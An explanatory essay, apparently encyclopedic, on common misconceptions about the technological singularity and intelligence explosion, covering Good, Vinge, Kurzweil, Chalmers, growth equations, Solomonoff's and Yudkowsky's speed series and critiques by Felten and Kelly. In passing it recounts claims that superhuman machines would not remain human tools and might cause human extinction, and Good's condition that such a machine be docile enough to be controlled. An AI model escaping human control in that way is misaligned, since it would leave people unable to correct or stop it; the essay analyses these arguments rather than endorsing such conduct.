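# Misconceptions about the technological singularity and the intelligence explosion, and the replies to them

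## What the argument says, and the three ideas called the singularity

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, the improved systems do so faster, and capability rises far above the human level. "Technological singularity" is a looser term that writers use for at least three claims: the intelligence explosion, accelerating change, and the event horizon thesis. Accelerating change is the claim that technology improves along smooth, predictable exponential curves. The event horizon thesis is the claim that nobody can predict the future once minds smarter than ours exist. People who accept one of the three often accept the others, and critics often treat them as a single theory. As a result, a slowdown in computer chip progress can seem to disprove the argument for an intelligence explosion, even though chips are not part of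 that argument.

### Good's argument

The usual form of the argument comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Much of the paper is about a theory of how brains represent meaning, and the argument for an explosion takes only a few sentences. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design even better machines. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, that human intelligence would fall far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

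Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but people who quote that last remark tend to leave the condition out. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) includes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, ends the quotation just before it.

The weak word in Good's passage is "unquestionably". Even if each machine can design a better one, the improvements might shrink so quickly that they add up to very little. Good says that the machines would improve but not how large each improvement would be, and most of the serious argument since then has been about that size.

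Good had been more careful a few years earlier. In a footnote to *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which doesn't imply infinite speed or growth. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to settle for machines that translate languages and write poetry at great speed but without much inspiration. He thought it "odds on", or more likely than not, that no such ceiling exists. He noted that a selfish machine might decline to design its own replacement, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Designing a replacement and improving itself both count as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do that work. A program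 that edits its own code is one example. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable machine for a very long time.

Alan Turing and John von Neumann expressed similar ideas before Good did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing writing in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip our "feeble powers". Good described an "explosion" of machine design as early as 1959. Von Neumann came close to describing the mechanism in lectures of 1949. He argued that an automaton below a certain level of complexity can only build automata simpler than itself, but that one above that level can build more complex ones, in a process that "can become explosive".

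### Where the word comes from

Von Neumann is also the usual source for the word "singularity", though the evidence for this is weaker. In an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary, not a quotation, and it doesn't mention machines. The sentence just before it is about von Neumann's fear that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman minds. George Dvorsky, in a list of singularity myths for Gizmodo, reads Ulam's sentence about the singularity as a warning that humanity might lose control of its technologies, but nothing in Ulam's text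 supports that reading. Von Neumann described the mechanism elsewhere and may have used the word in this conversation, but nothing here shows that he connected them.

Vinge introduced the term "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article, according to Chalmers, and his 1993 paper made it more widely known. He argued that creating greater-than-human intelligence would cause the singularity, and that this intelligence could come from computers, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He chose the name because at that point "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to find that their most careful extrapolations ended in something they could not describe.

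The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the word to a wide audience with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and gave it a third meaning. He defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Smarter-than-human machines are part of his forecast but not of that definition. According to MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), the forecast rests on the idea that information technology develops exponentially and at a predictable rate, and Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about twenty thousand years of progress instead of one hundred.

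### Three schools and their quarrel

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity in a 2007 post for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI and was then called the Singularity Institute. For each school, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

Kurzweil is the chief advocate of the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because technological change feeds on itself. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

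The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that technology which improves on those brains will make the future different in kind. The strong version adds that you cannot know what a smarter mind will do unless you are that smart yourself. For example, to know where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move, you must play chess at its level. On this view, the future after smarter-than-human minds appear is therefore absolutely unpredictable.

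Yudkowsky put Good and himself in the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so that technology which raises intelligence closes a loop. In the strong version each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits. (A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.)

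The three core claims are compatible and lend each other some support, but the three strong claims contradict one another, so at most one of them can be right. For example, someone who extends today's hardware curve to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is predicting a world that Vinge's school calls unpredictable. They are also assuming that the curve will keep its slope after much faster minds have taken over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

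Yudkowsky complained of people who mash the three schools together, but the mixing began with the founders. Vinge's 1993 paper contains all three. He quotes Good at length, calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the event, and says that our models fail beyond it. He also bases his forecast largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of computer hardware, and says that a levelling-off in hardware performance would be one symptom of a singularity that was never going to happen. A critic who points to slowing chips therefore has a fair case against Vinge's forecast. Yudkowsky did the same in a 1996 article, which relied on hardware trends for its estimate. Chalmers notes that the article was later labelled "obsolete".

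The slowing of chip progress is much weaker evidence against Good's argument. In a later summary of its position, the Singularity Institute wrote that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur. It suspected that AI was mainly a software problem and would not "fall to Moore's Law", the trend of transistor counts on a chip doubling roughly every two years. Slower growth in those counts doesn't contradict this position, though one can still doubt it.

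Sceptics also carry objections over between the other schools. A sceptic may say that if nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence, then all talk of an explosion and its dangers is empty. This is a good objection to the strong event horizon claim, but I don't think it refutes anything else.

The chess example shows why the strong claim fails, because a spectator who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still expect it to win. Vinge made predictions about outcomes too. He expected that superhuman machines would not remain anyone's tools, and he considered human extinction possible.

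### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

Chalmers turned Good's sentences into an argument with numbered premises, so that an opponent has to say which one is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The premises then run:

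1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after AI exists, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after AI+ exists, there will be AI++.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing prevents it. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a transition that took fifty years would fit his argument. These qualifications make his conclusion much weaker than Yudkowsky's strong claim, and easier to defend.

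He offers two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it faster. He concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly hard.

Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since a more accurate copy of a brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

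Chalmers argues for premise 3 by induction. The first AI+ exceeds its creator's intelligence by some ratio. If every system can create a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the sequence eventually passes any given level of intelligence. At a gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. The argument depends on the ratio holding up, an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

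Chalmers thinks the most promising way to oppose the argument is to attack this thesis. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain yields a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers replies that small differences in ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing, for example, designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. That reply is weak because it compares two people at one moment, while the thesis concerns successive designers, each of whom has to find improvements after the previous ones have taken the easiest. A journal symposium produced 26 commentaries on the paper. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers expressed mild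 disappointment that none of them had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

The defeaters have drawn more mockery. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers would not define his terms and that he attached the escape clause "absent defeaters" to every line. The published paper answers both complaints by defining the terms and limiting defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using a capacity they have: disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of desire to build successors, or active prevention by others. Chalmers observes that the conclusion would be close to trivial if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity.

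A shortage of resources, one item on that list, still causes trouble. Chalmers admits in a footnote that it might count either as an obstacle to using a capacity or as a sign that the capacity was never there. Suppose that superhuman AI researchers stall because they lack computing power. If the shortage counts as a defeater, the argument survives even though there is no explosion. A defender could answer every objection about bottlenecks this way without predicting anything.

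### Four things that have to be true

The better critics address the same argument as Chalmers. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad divides the hypothesis into three components: a quantity, accelerated growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. The quantity he examines is the general intelligence of artificial agents, which grows through recursive self-improvement. The argument is easier to test against evidence if it is divided into four parts and resources are considered separately from the defeaters.

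The argument requires a machine that can do AI research. Matching an average human would not be enough, because the average human cannot do AI research. Chalmers points out that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level overall, provided it could design a better one. He also restates the argument without any general notion of intelligence, using a capacity, such as programming, that helps to build systems with more of that capacity.

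Each round of improvement must help the next enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements. This is the proportionality thesis stated in terms of research, and economists try to estimate it with a returns parameter.

The argument requires that no bottleneck limit the pace of AI research. A bottleneck is an input, such as computing power or time for experiments, that slows research because extra AI labour cannot replace it.

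The argument also requires that intelligence can exceed the human level. Chalmers thinks it unlikely that evolution happened to stop just short of the maximum. Fewer critics deny this part outright than any of the other three.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent. None of the premises depends on a particular date, a trend in hardware, or a machine being conscious or hostile.

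### Lists of misconceptions, and three verdicts

People who expect a singularity wrote the best-known lists of misconceptions about it. Muehlhauser, who compiled *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* (2011) for the forum LessWrong, held that there are "good scientific and philosophical reasons" to expect one. Dvorsky calls doubt about the singularity "Singularity denialism" and compares it to climate change denial.

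Their choice of opponents shows the effect. Eight of the 17 quoted examples in Muehlhauser's list come from one collection of short remarks by technology figures. One reader suggested retitling the post "Criticisms of Criticisms of intelligence explosion". Another claimed that his own objections were better than those of the "Tech Luminaries", and a third replied that this wasn't a bold claim, given what the list contained. Muehlhauser later added stronger material, including the economist Robin Hanson's argument that minds, like cities, improve gradually because their parts depend on one another. But neither list includes diminishing returns, which Chalmers had already singled out, or a shortage of computing power.

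It is fairer to sort the objections into three groups. The first group is misreadings, which attack a claim that the argument does not make. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, objected that a singularity means "infinite (or at least extremely large) intelligence" and that computers cannot grow without limit. He is right about the limit, but Good's argument requires only intelligence far above ours, and Chalmers explicitly sets the infinite version aside. Hawkins would need to show that the limits lie near the human level.

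An objection is invalid when its conclusion does not follow from its premises. For example, the chip executive T. J. Rodgers compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life: "if it were there, we would have seen it by now." Muehlhauser correctly replied "Not true", but did not explain why. The explosion is supposed to begin once machines can do AI research, so even a believer would not expect to have seen it in the decades before any machine could.

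The remaining verdict, open dispute, applies to objections that the evidence does not settle. The main example is diminishing returns, which Chalmers called perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. Neither his comparison with Turing nor the mere possibility that successive improvements shrink settles the question. Doing so would take measurements of how much research each improvement in AI requires.

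The same verdicts apply to defenders. Dvorsky lists "Accelerating Change is the Singularity" as a myth and blames Kurzweil's followers for it. But his first evidence against the claim that the singularity will never happen is that Moore's law "appears to be unhindered".

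## Hardware trends and self-improvement are different kinds of growth

Dvorsky cites the continued success of Moore's law as evidence for the singularity, treating an exponential trend in hardware as the intelligence explosion, or at least its first stage. This is the most common confusion about the subject, and critics share it. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, arrives at the singularity by extrapolating exponential technological growth. The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, starts from Moore's law, adds exponential growth in brain science, and extrapolates until humans have made themselves obsolete. Both then argue against the result, but neither extrapolation includes a machine that designs better machines, which is the whole of Good's argument.

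### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's theory is more careful than most summaries of it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that technology is an evolutionary process in which the methods produced at one stage help create the next, so the pace of change rises exponentially. In his account, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but another method then replaces it and the overall trend continues.

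Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of how much computing speed $1,000 bought for 49 machines, going back to the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 US census. Relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits followed, so the integrated circuits that Moore's law describes are the fifth technology in the series. Kurzweil found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He attributes the shortening partly to a second kind of feedback, in which people spend more on developing computing as it becomes cheaper.

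Kurzweil's theory does include feedback. In his equations, computing power per dollar is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. The result is ordinary exponential growth. To match the shortening doubling times, he adds spending that grows exponentially at a separate rate. This gives a "double exponential", in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The general formula he prints for this case is wrong, since it simplifies to an exponential in the square of time, but his equations do give a double exponential when solved correctly, and the curve he fits to the data is one. In both versions, computing power stays finite at every date. Kurzweil acknowledges this, saying that growth will only appear infinite to people with our present limits.

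The law does not include a feedback loop in which the product improves the producer. Over the century in Kurzweil's chart, better computers gave engineers better tools, but the engineers stayed the same. He extends the same formula to about 2059, when he expected one cent to buy the computing power of all human brains on Earth combined. Yet the same essay imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who use their abilities to become more intelligent still. That is an intelligence explosion, but the formula doesn't change to account for the work of those scientists.

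### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The difference is easiest to see in two equations. Let I be some measure of capability, and let dI/dt be the rate at which it grows. Exponential growth follows

dI/dt = kI

where k is a constant. Capability grows by the same percentage each year, and the doubling time is always 0.69/k. If k is 0.1 per year, I doubles about every seven years, whether it starts at one or at a billion.

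Now suppose that greater capability also raises the percentage by which capability grows:

dI/dt = kI^p, with p above 1

Each doubling is now quicker than the one before it. If I starts at 1, the formula reaches infinity at time 1/((p − 1)k), which makes the growth hyperbolic. The table shows how growth depends on p when k is 0.1 and I starts at 1.

| p | First doubling | Second | Third | Formula reaches infinity |
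|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 6.2 years | 5.8 years | after 100 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | after 10 years |

People often confuse the two kinds of growth. For example, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains the word "singularity" using a function that shoots off towards infinity, then illustrates it with Kurzweil's exponential trend, even though an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date.

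Data may not settle which kind of growth is under way. In the row for p = 1.1, growth is hard to distinguish from an exponential for the first decade or two, but it later becomes far faster. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth in models of this type. His finding is about the models and doesn't establish whether p is above 1 for AI research.

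Growth with shrinking doubling times reaches infinity in finite time only if those times add up to a finite total. If successive doublings take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on), the total time grows without limit, so the curve never reaches infinity. Kurzweil's double exponential behaves roughly like this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord points to a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, and argues that true hyperbolic growth is harder to get than recent economic models suggest.

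### Why the infinity is not a prediction

A quantity does not become infinite just because an equation that models it does. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster published a hyperbolic model of world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The essay *1960* explains that the choice of day was mostly a joke. Fertility fell and the trend broke down, and *singularity as phase transition* (2011) cites United Nations projections in which the old pattern ended long before 2026. The formula would have failed even if fertility had stayed high, because people take time to grow up and have children, so a population cannot double in a week.

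An AI feedback loop also has a generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. Ord shows that growth towards infinity requires this time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If any step in the loop has a minimum duration, the hyperbolic formula must eventually stop describing the loop's growth.

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a related point in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first in a series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in 2018. A literal singularity would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to fall to zero, and he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting that. He was right about this, but he also said that virtually nothing grows faster than exponentially, and his next post treats all such growth as ruled out, which doesn't follow. In a comment on the first post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied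 that almost every measure of human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, 0.1 and then 1 per cent.

Economic history fits Christiano's reply. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter cites Robin Hanson's estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years once farming began, and every 15 years in the industrial era. A hyperbolic formula can fit a stretch of history like this reasonably well and still be useless near the date when it reaches infinity. Hutter uses "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level and "intelligence singularity" for infinite intelligence in finite time.

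### The speed example

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the missing loop into a model. He imagined a time when machines can do computer science as well as people can. Let c be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Money spent on computers adds artificial researchers, and it adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. Computing in turn gets cheaper at a rate proportional to c. Solomonoff set that rate so that a community of size 1 would halve the cost every four years. Combining the two relations gives

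dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where A is about 0.17 and R is the rate of spending. The c² means that growth approaches the p = 2 case in the table. R = 1 means that a year's spending, at starting prices, buys machines equal to the whole human computer science community. The formula then reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. So cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the infinity less than fivefold.

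Solomonoff wrote that infinities like this one usually show that the equations are breaking down, and he did not predict one. He expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case. The assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. Until then, it had done so only because radically new technologies kept appearing.

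Later authors reduced the idea to a simple series. The best-known version is Yudkowsky's from 1996, which Chalmers and Hutter quote. Suppose that human designers double the speed of chips every 24 months, indefinitely. Then machines that are as good at the work as the humans take over. On today's chips they think as fast as the humans, but they run on the chips they design. Each doubling still takes 24 months of thinking.

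The first doubling takes 24 months. The designers then think twice as fast, so they do the next 24 months' worth of thinking in 12. The following doublings take 6 months, 3 months, 1.5 months, and so on. Together, all the doublings take 24 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 48 months. Human designers would complete two doublings in the same time.

After ten doublings the chips are about a thousand times faster, and only a day and a half of the 48 months remains. The eleventh doubling has to take about 17 hours, including making and installing the chips. No factory could do that, so the scenario becomes impossible long before speeds reach infinity. The date also depends on how often the designers switch to faster chips. If they switched after every small improvement instead of waiting for a full doubling, the formula would reach infinity after about 35 months.

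The series needs several assumptions:

- The machines can do all of the design work, at least as well as the human teams did.
- Their thinking speeds up in step with the chips.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each takes 1.5 times as much, the doublings take 24, 18 and 13.5 months and so on, and sum to 96. If each takes twice as much, every doubling takes 24 months and Moore's law simply carries on. If each takes three times as much, progress slows down.
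- Every other step speeds up as well. If manufacturing always takes three months, the doublings take 27, 15, 9 and 6 months, and settle towards three months each.
- Someone keeps paying for the new chips and gives them to the designers.
- Chips can go on getting faster, which the laws of physics do not allow forever.

The third assumption, which economists express through the returns parameter, matters most because changing that parameter alone turns the same loop into an explosion, a steady trend or a slowdown.

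Relaxing the fourth assumption removes the infinity but not necessarily the explosion. Growth that doubles every three months is exponential, and it still multiplies chip speed a thousandfold in two and a half years. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with the first human-made critical nuclear reaction, in 1942, though he says he does not mean it as an argument by analogy. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small fraction of neutrons that were released late. With the same multiplication from the prompt neutrons alone, growth would still have been exponential, but the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, leaving no time to shut the reactor down.

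A faster designer is not necessarily more intelligent. Chalmers calls the series a "speed explosion" and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. If the two were combined, with each generation also 10 per cent more intelligent, the 49 generations needed for a hundredfold gain in intelligence would all fit within the same four years. A defender who uses the series to argue for superintelligence still has to justify that 10 per cent gain separately.

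### What Moore's law can tell us

The end of Moore's law would not refute Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, because that argument does not rely on faster chips. It would not refute Kurzweil's theory either, since he wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end "no later than the year 2019" and expected three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

Some critics go further and question all exponential trends. A Stanford web page, *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth*, draws on the physicist Theodore Modis, who holds that growth which looks exponential at first usually levels off in an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees about individual technologies but not about the sequence of technologies, so the dispute is over whether new methods will keep arriving in time to continue the exponential trend. His evidence that they will is a handful of past replacements, which is weak support for a century of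 forecasts. But the page treats the weakness of Kurzweil's curve as a weakness of the singularity in general, which doesn't follow. As with Hawkins's objection, growth would have to level off near the human level for this argument to work.

The inference has some force against the speed explosion, which needs faster or cheaper chips. Solomonoff said his own equations depend on them too. Slower hardware progress would also leave AI researchers, human or artificial, with less computing power for their experiments.

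Continued hardware growth does not prove the argument for an intelligence explosion either. Human engineers produced the Moore's law trend, and they could continue it for decades without machines doing any of the engineering. By Felten's figures, fifty years of Moore's law multiplied computing capacity by about ten billion, and no intelligence explosion followed. Kurzweil accepts that hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines.

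Hutter points out that if the speed example is valid, Moore's law implies its own breakdown, through acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect. If machines took over chip design and the old trend simply continued, progress would therefore be slower than someone who accepts the example should expect. It would mean that the much faster designers were only just keeping up with the rising difficulty of the work.

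### The "knee" of the curve

Popular accounts of exponential growth often give the curve a "knee", where slow growth suddenly turns fast. Kurzweil encourages this idea with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after that. The emperor can easily supply the rice for the first half of the board, but the second half ruins him. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, which put the world at the start of the second half. He also describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth.

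An exponential curve has no particular point at which it takes off. If the number of grains on a chessboard doubles with each square, starting from one, every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined. The apparent bend on a graph depends on where the graph ends. Whichever square comes last, the one four places before it is a sixteenth as high, so the curve always seems to take off just before the right-hand edge. If you add ten more squares and rescale the graph to fit, the part that looked steep will look flat. The shape of an exponential is therefore no evidence that the dramatic part is about to begin, and people could have made the same argument at any time in the last century.

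Exponential growth can still cross real thresholds, but they are set by something outside the curve. The emperor is in trouble once he owes more rice than he has. Similarly, it would matter a great deal if the cost of running an AI researcher fell below the salary of a human one. To estimate when that would happen, you would need to know both costs, which you can't learn from the shape of the curve. Hyperbolic growth differs because its doubling time depends on how far along the curve you are.

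### Felten's argument from chess

Even truly exponential growth in hardware may bring very little benefit. Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but never gives its owner a wealth explosion. Computing power has grown much faster than that, but people value it mainly for what they can do with it, and he thinks efforts to turn it into things like better health have sharply diminishing returns.

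Felten's best evidence is computer chess. Elo ratings are defined so that a player rated 100 points above another should take 64 per cent of the points between them. From the 1980s to 2018, the rating of the best chess programs rose by about 50 points a year, in a nearly straight line, while computing capacity and the performance of algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten argues that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponential gains in a machine's intelligence would bring only linear gains in its ability to design others. He models this as intelligence growing at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. Intelligence at time T then grows roughly as T × log(T), which is barely faster than a straight line.

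Some readers objected that the straight line depends on the choice of scale. In *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten agreed that anyone can turn a linear measure into an exponential one by exponentiating it, and that the exponentiated version of Elo makes exactly the same predictions about games. He preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the AI debate, and because the US Chess Federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. These are good reasons to use Elo to compare chess players, but they don't show that 100 points are worth the same to a machine designer at every level. One reader, Sami Liedes, pointed out that chess results only rank players. The chip example avoids this problem because operations per second have a physical meaning.

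A more serious weakness is that the chess graph does not show self-improvement. Engineers supplied the faster computers and better algorithms, and a program's skill at chess did not help it design a stronger program. The graph shows the return on computing in one task, while Good's argument depends on the return in AI research. Chess skill also has a limit, which is perfect play. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3600, when the best programs were already at 3400 or 3500.

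Felten's argument still shows that Good was not justified in saying "unquestionably", and that we can't infer the growth of machine intelligence from the growth of hardware. Defenders of the intelligence explosion had already recognised the possibility of diminishing returns. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had described an "intelligence fizzle", in which each linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. Felten finds it very plausible that AI research is like chess, but he says we can't know for sure, so the dispute remains open.

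### Computing power that money buys

Training compute, the total computation used to train an AI model, can grow quickly without recursive self-improvement. It depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how many dollars the developer spends. Kurzweil and Solomonoff both separate these two factors in their equations, and anyone reading a chart of rising training compute should too.

Suppose the compute behind the largest models grows fourfold in a year. At Felten's figure of 60 per cent a year for Moore's law, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of 1.6 and larger budgets for the remaining 2.5. A company that spends 2.5 times as much may well get a far better model. But investors' money paid for that improvement, which would have happened even if no AI system had done any research.

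Money can be part of a loop, since impressive models attract investment that pays for better models. This is Kurzweil's second kind of feedback. A budget that grows 2.5 times a year grows nearly ten-thousandfold in a decade, and eventually the economy cannot pay for it. Software improvement doesn't have this limit. AI might make the economy itself grow much faster. Yudkowsky cites Hanson's model, in which emulated human brains do skilled work and the world economy doubles every few months. He points out that this is still a different thesis from the intelligence explosion, because nobody in the model is smarter than a human or invents anything that is.

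Fast progress while budgets are rising is therefore weak evidence of recursive self-improvement. Stronger evidence would be progress that sped up because AI systems were doing more of the research, while spending and the number of human researchers stayed the same.

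## Intelligence as a single scale, consciousness and other supposed requirements

For the loop to start, machines have to be able to do AI research, which is a fairly specific job. People write and debug training programs, choose data, think of changes that might help, run experiments and interpret the results. Machines that did all this as well as people do could take over the work, whatever else they lacked. Many objections to an intelligence explosion add further requirements, such as a single quantity called intelligence, a body and a childhood, or consciousness.

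### Kelly's squirrel

The best-known attack on the idea of a single scale is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay from The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. He objects to picturing intelligence as a ladder, with small animals on the lower rungs, humans above them and superhuman machines at the top, because nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no person can do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

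Ed Felten, who drew the comparison with chess ratings, grants that intelligence has many dimensions but rejects the conclusion drawn from this. In Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, he points out that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is better than Felten at all of them, so they are better players however the skills are weighted. A machine that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than people in the same sense. One reader replied that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. This makes comparisons of intelligence harder to check, but not meaningless.

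Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people do, which makes sense only if machines and people can be compared in this way. He reasons that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. But trade-offs hold between designs with similar resources. A van's designer has to trade speed against load, yet the van still beats a horse and cart at both. Kelly's essay also lists 26 possible minds that would be superior to ours in some way, including the kind that Good's argument needs, one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind".

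Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a more careful version of Kelly's view. They consider dividing thinking into types of task, weighting each type and combining the results into one score. The same system might get very different scores under two equally reasonable sets of weights. They expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman ability at some tasks and surprising failures at others, and never to pass through a stage where it resembles a typical human. They also point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless intelligences can be ordered along a single axis.

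Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about the axis, and anyone who writes an equation such as dI/dt = kI has to say what I measures. It could be something narrower than intelligence, such as the rate at which a research group makes training more efficient. They also think a lopsided system is much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually everything. If so, an explosion might lead to something other than superintelligence, but it could still start as long as the lopsided system was good at AI research.

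### Definitions without a human yardstick

Defenders have tried to define intelligence in a way that doesn't depend on resembling a person. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, describe it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". The idea of optimisation comes from Yudkowsky, who explains it in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, on Read the Sequences, as the ability to hit small targets in a large search space. Shuffling a car's atoms at random would almost never produce anything that could travel, so an engineer who reliably designs working vehicles is hitting a tiny target among an enormous number of possible arrangements. "Cross-domain" excludes a chess computer, which hits small targets only in chess, and "efficient" means that success counts for less if it takes more resources.

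A system can be intelligent by this definition without thinking or feeling anything like a human. But the definition doesn't put intelligence on a single scale, because someone still has to decide which domains count and how much weight each gets. Chilson and Schwitzgebel start with a very similar definition, the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and conclude that no single number can represent intelligence.

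In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defends comparisons of intelligence without assuming a single scale. He describes concepts as "bundles of useful correlations". Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at free weights, on a weight machine and so on, and it doesn't require an essence of strength. "Smarter" can work the same way. This is enough to make talk of an intelligence explosion coherent, but claims about one would be true only if the correlations also held in machines. Correlations among people are weak evidence that they do. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel note, but nobody concludes that they are as capable as people in general.

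### An explosion without "intelligence"

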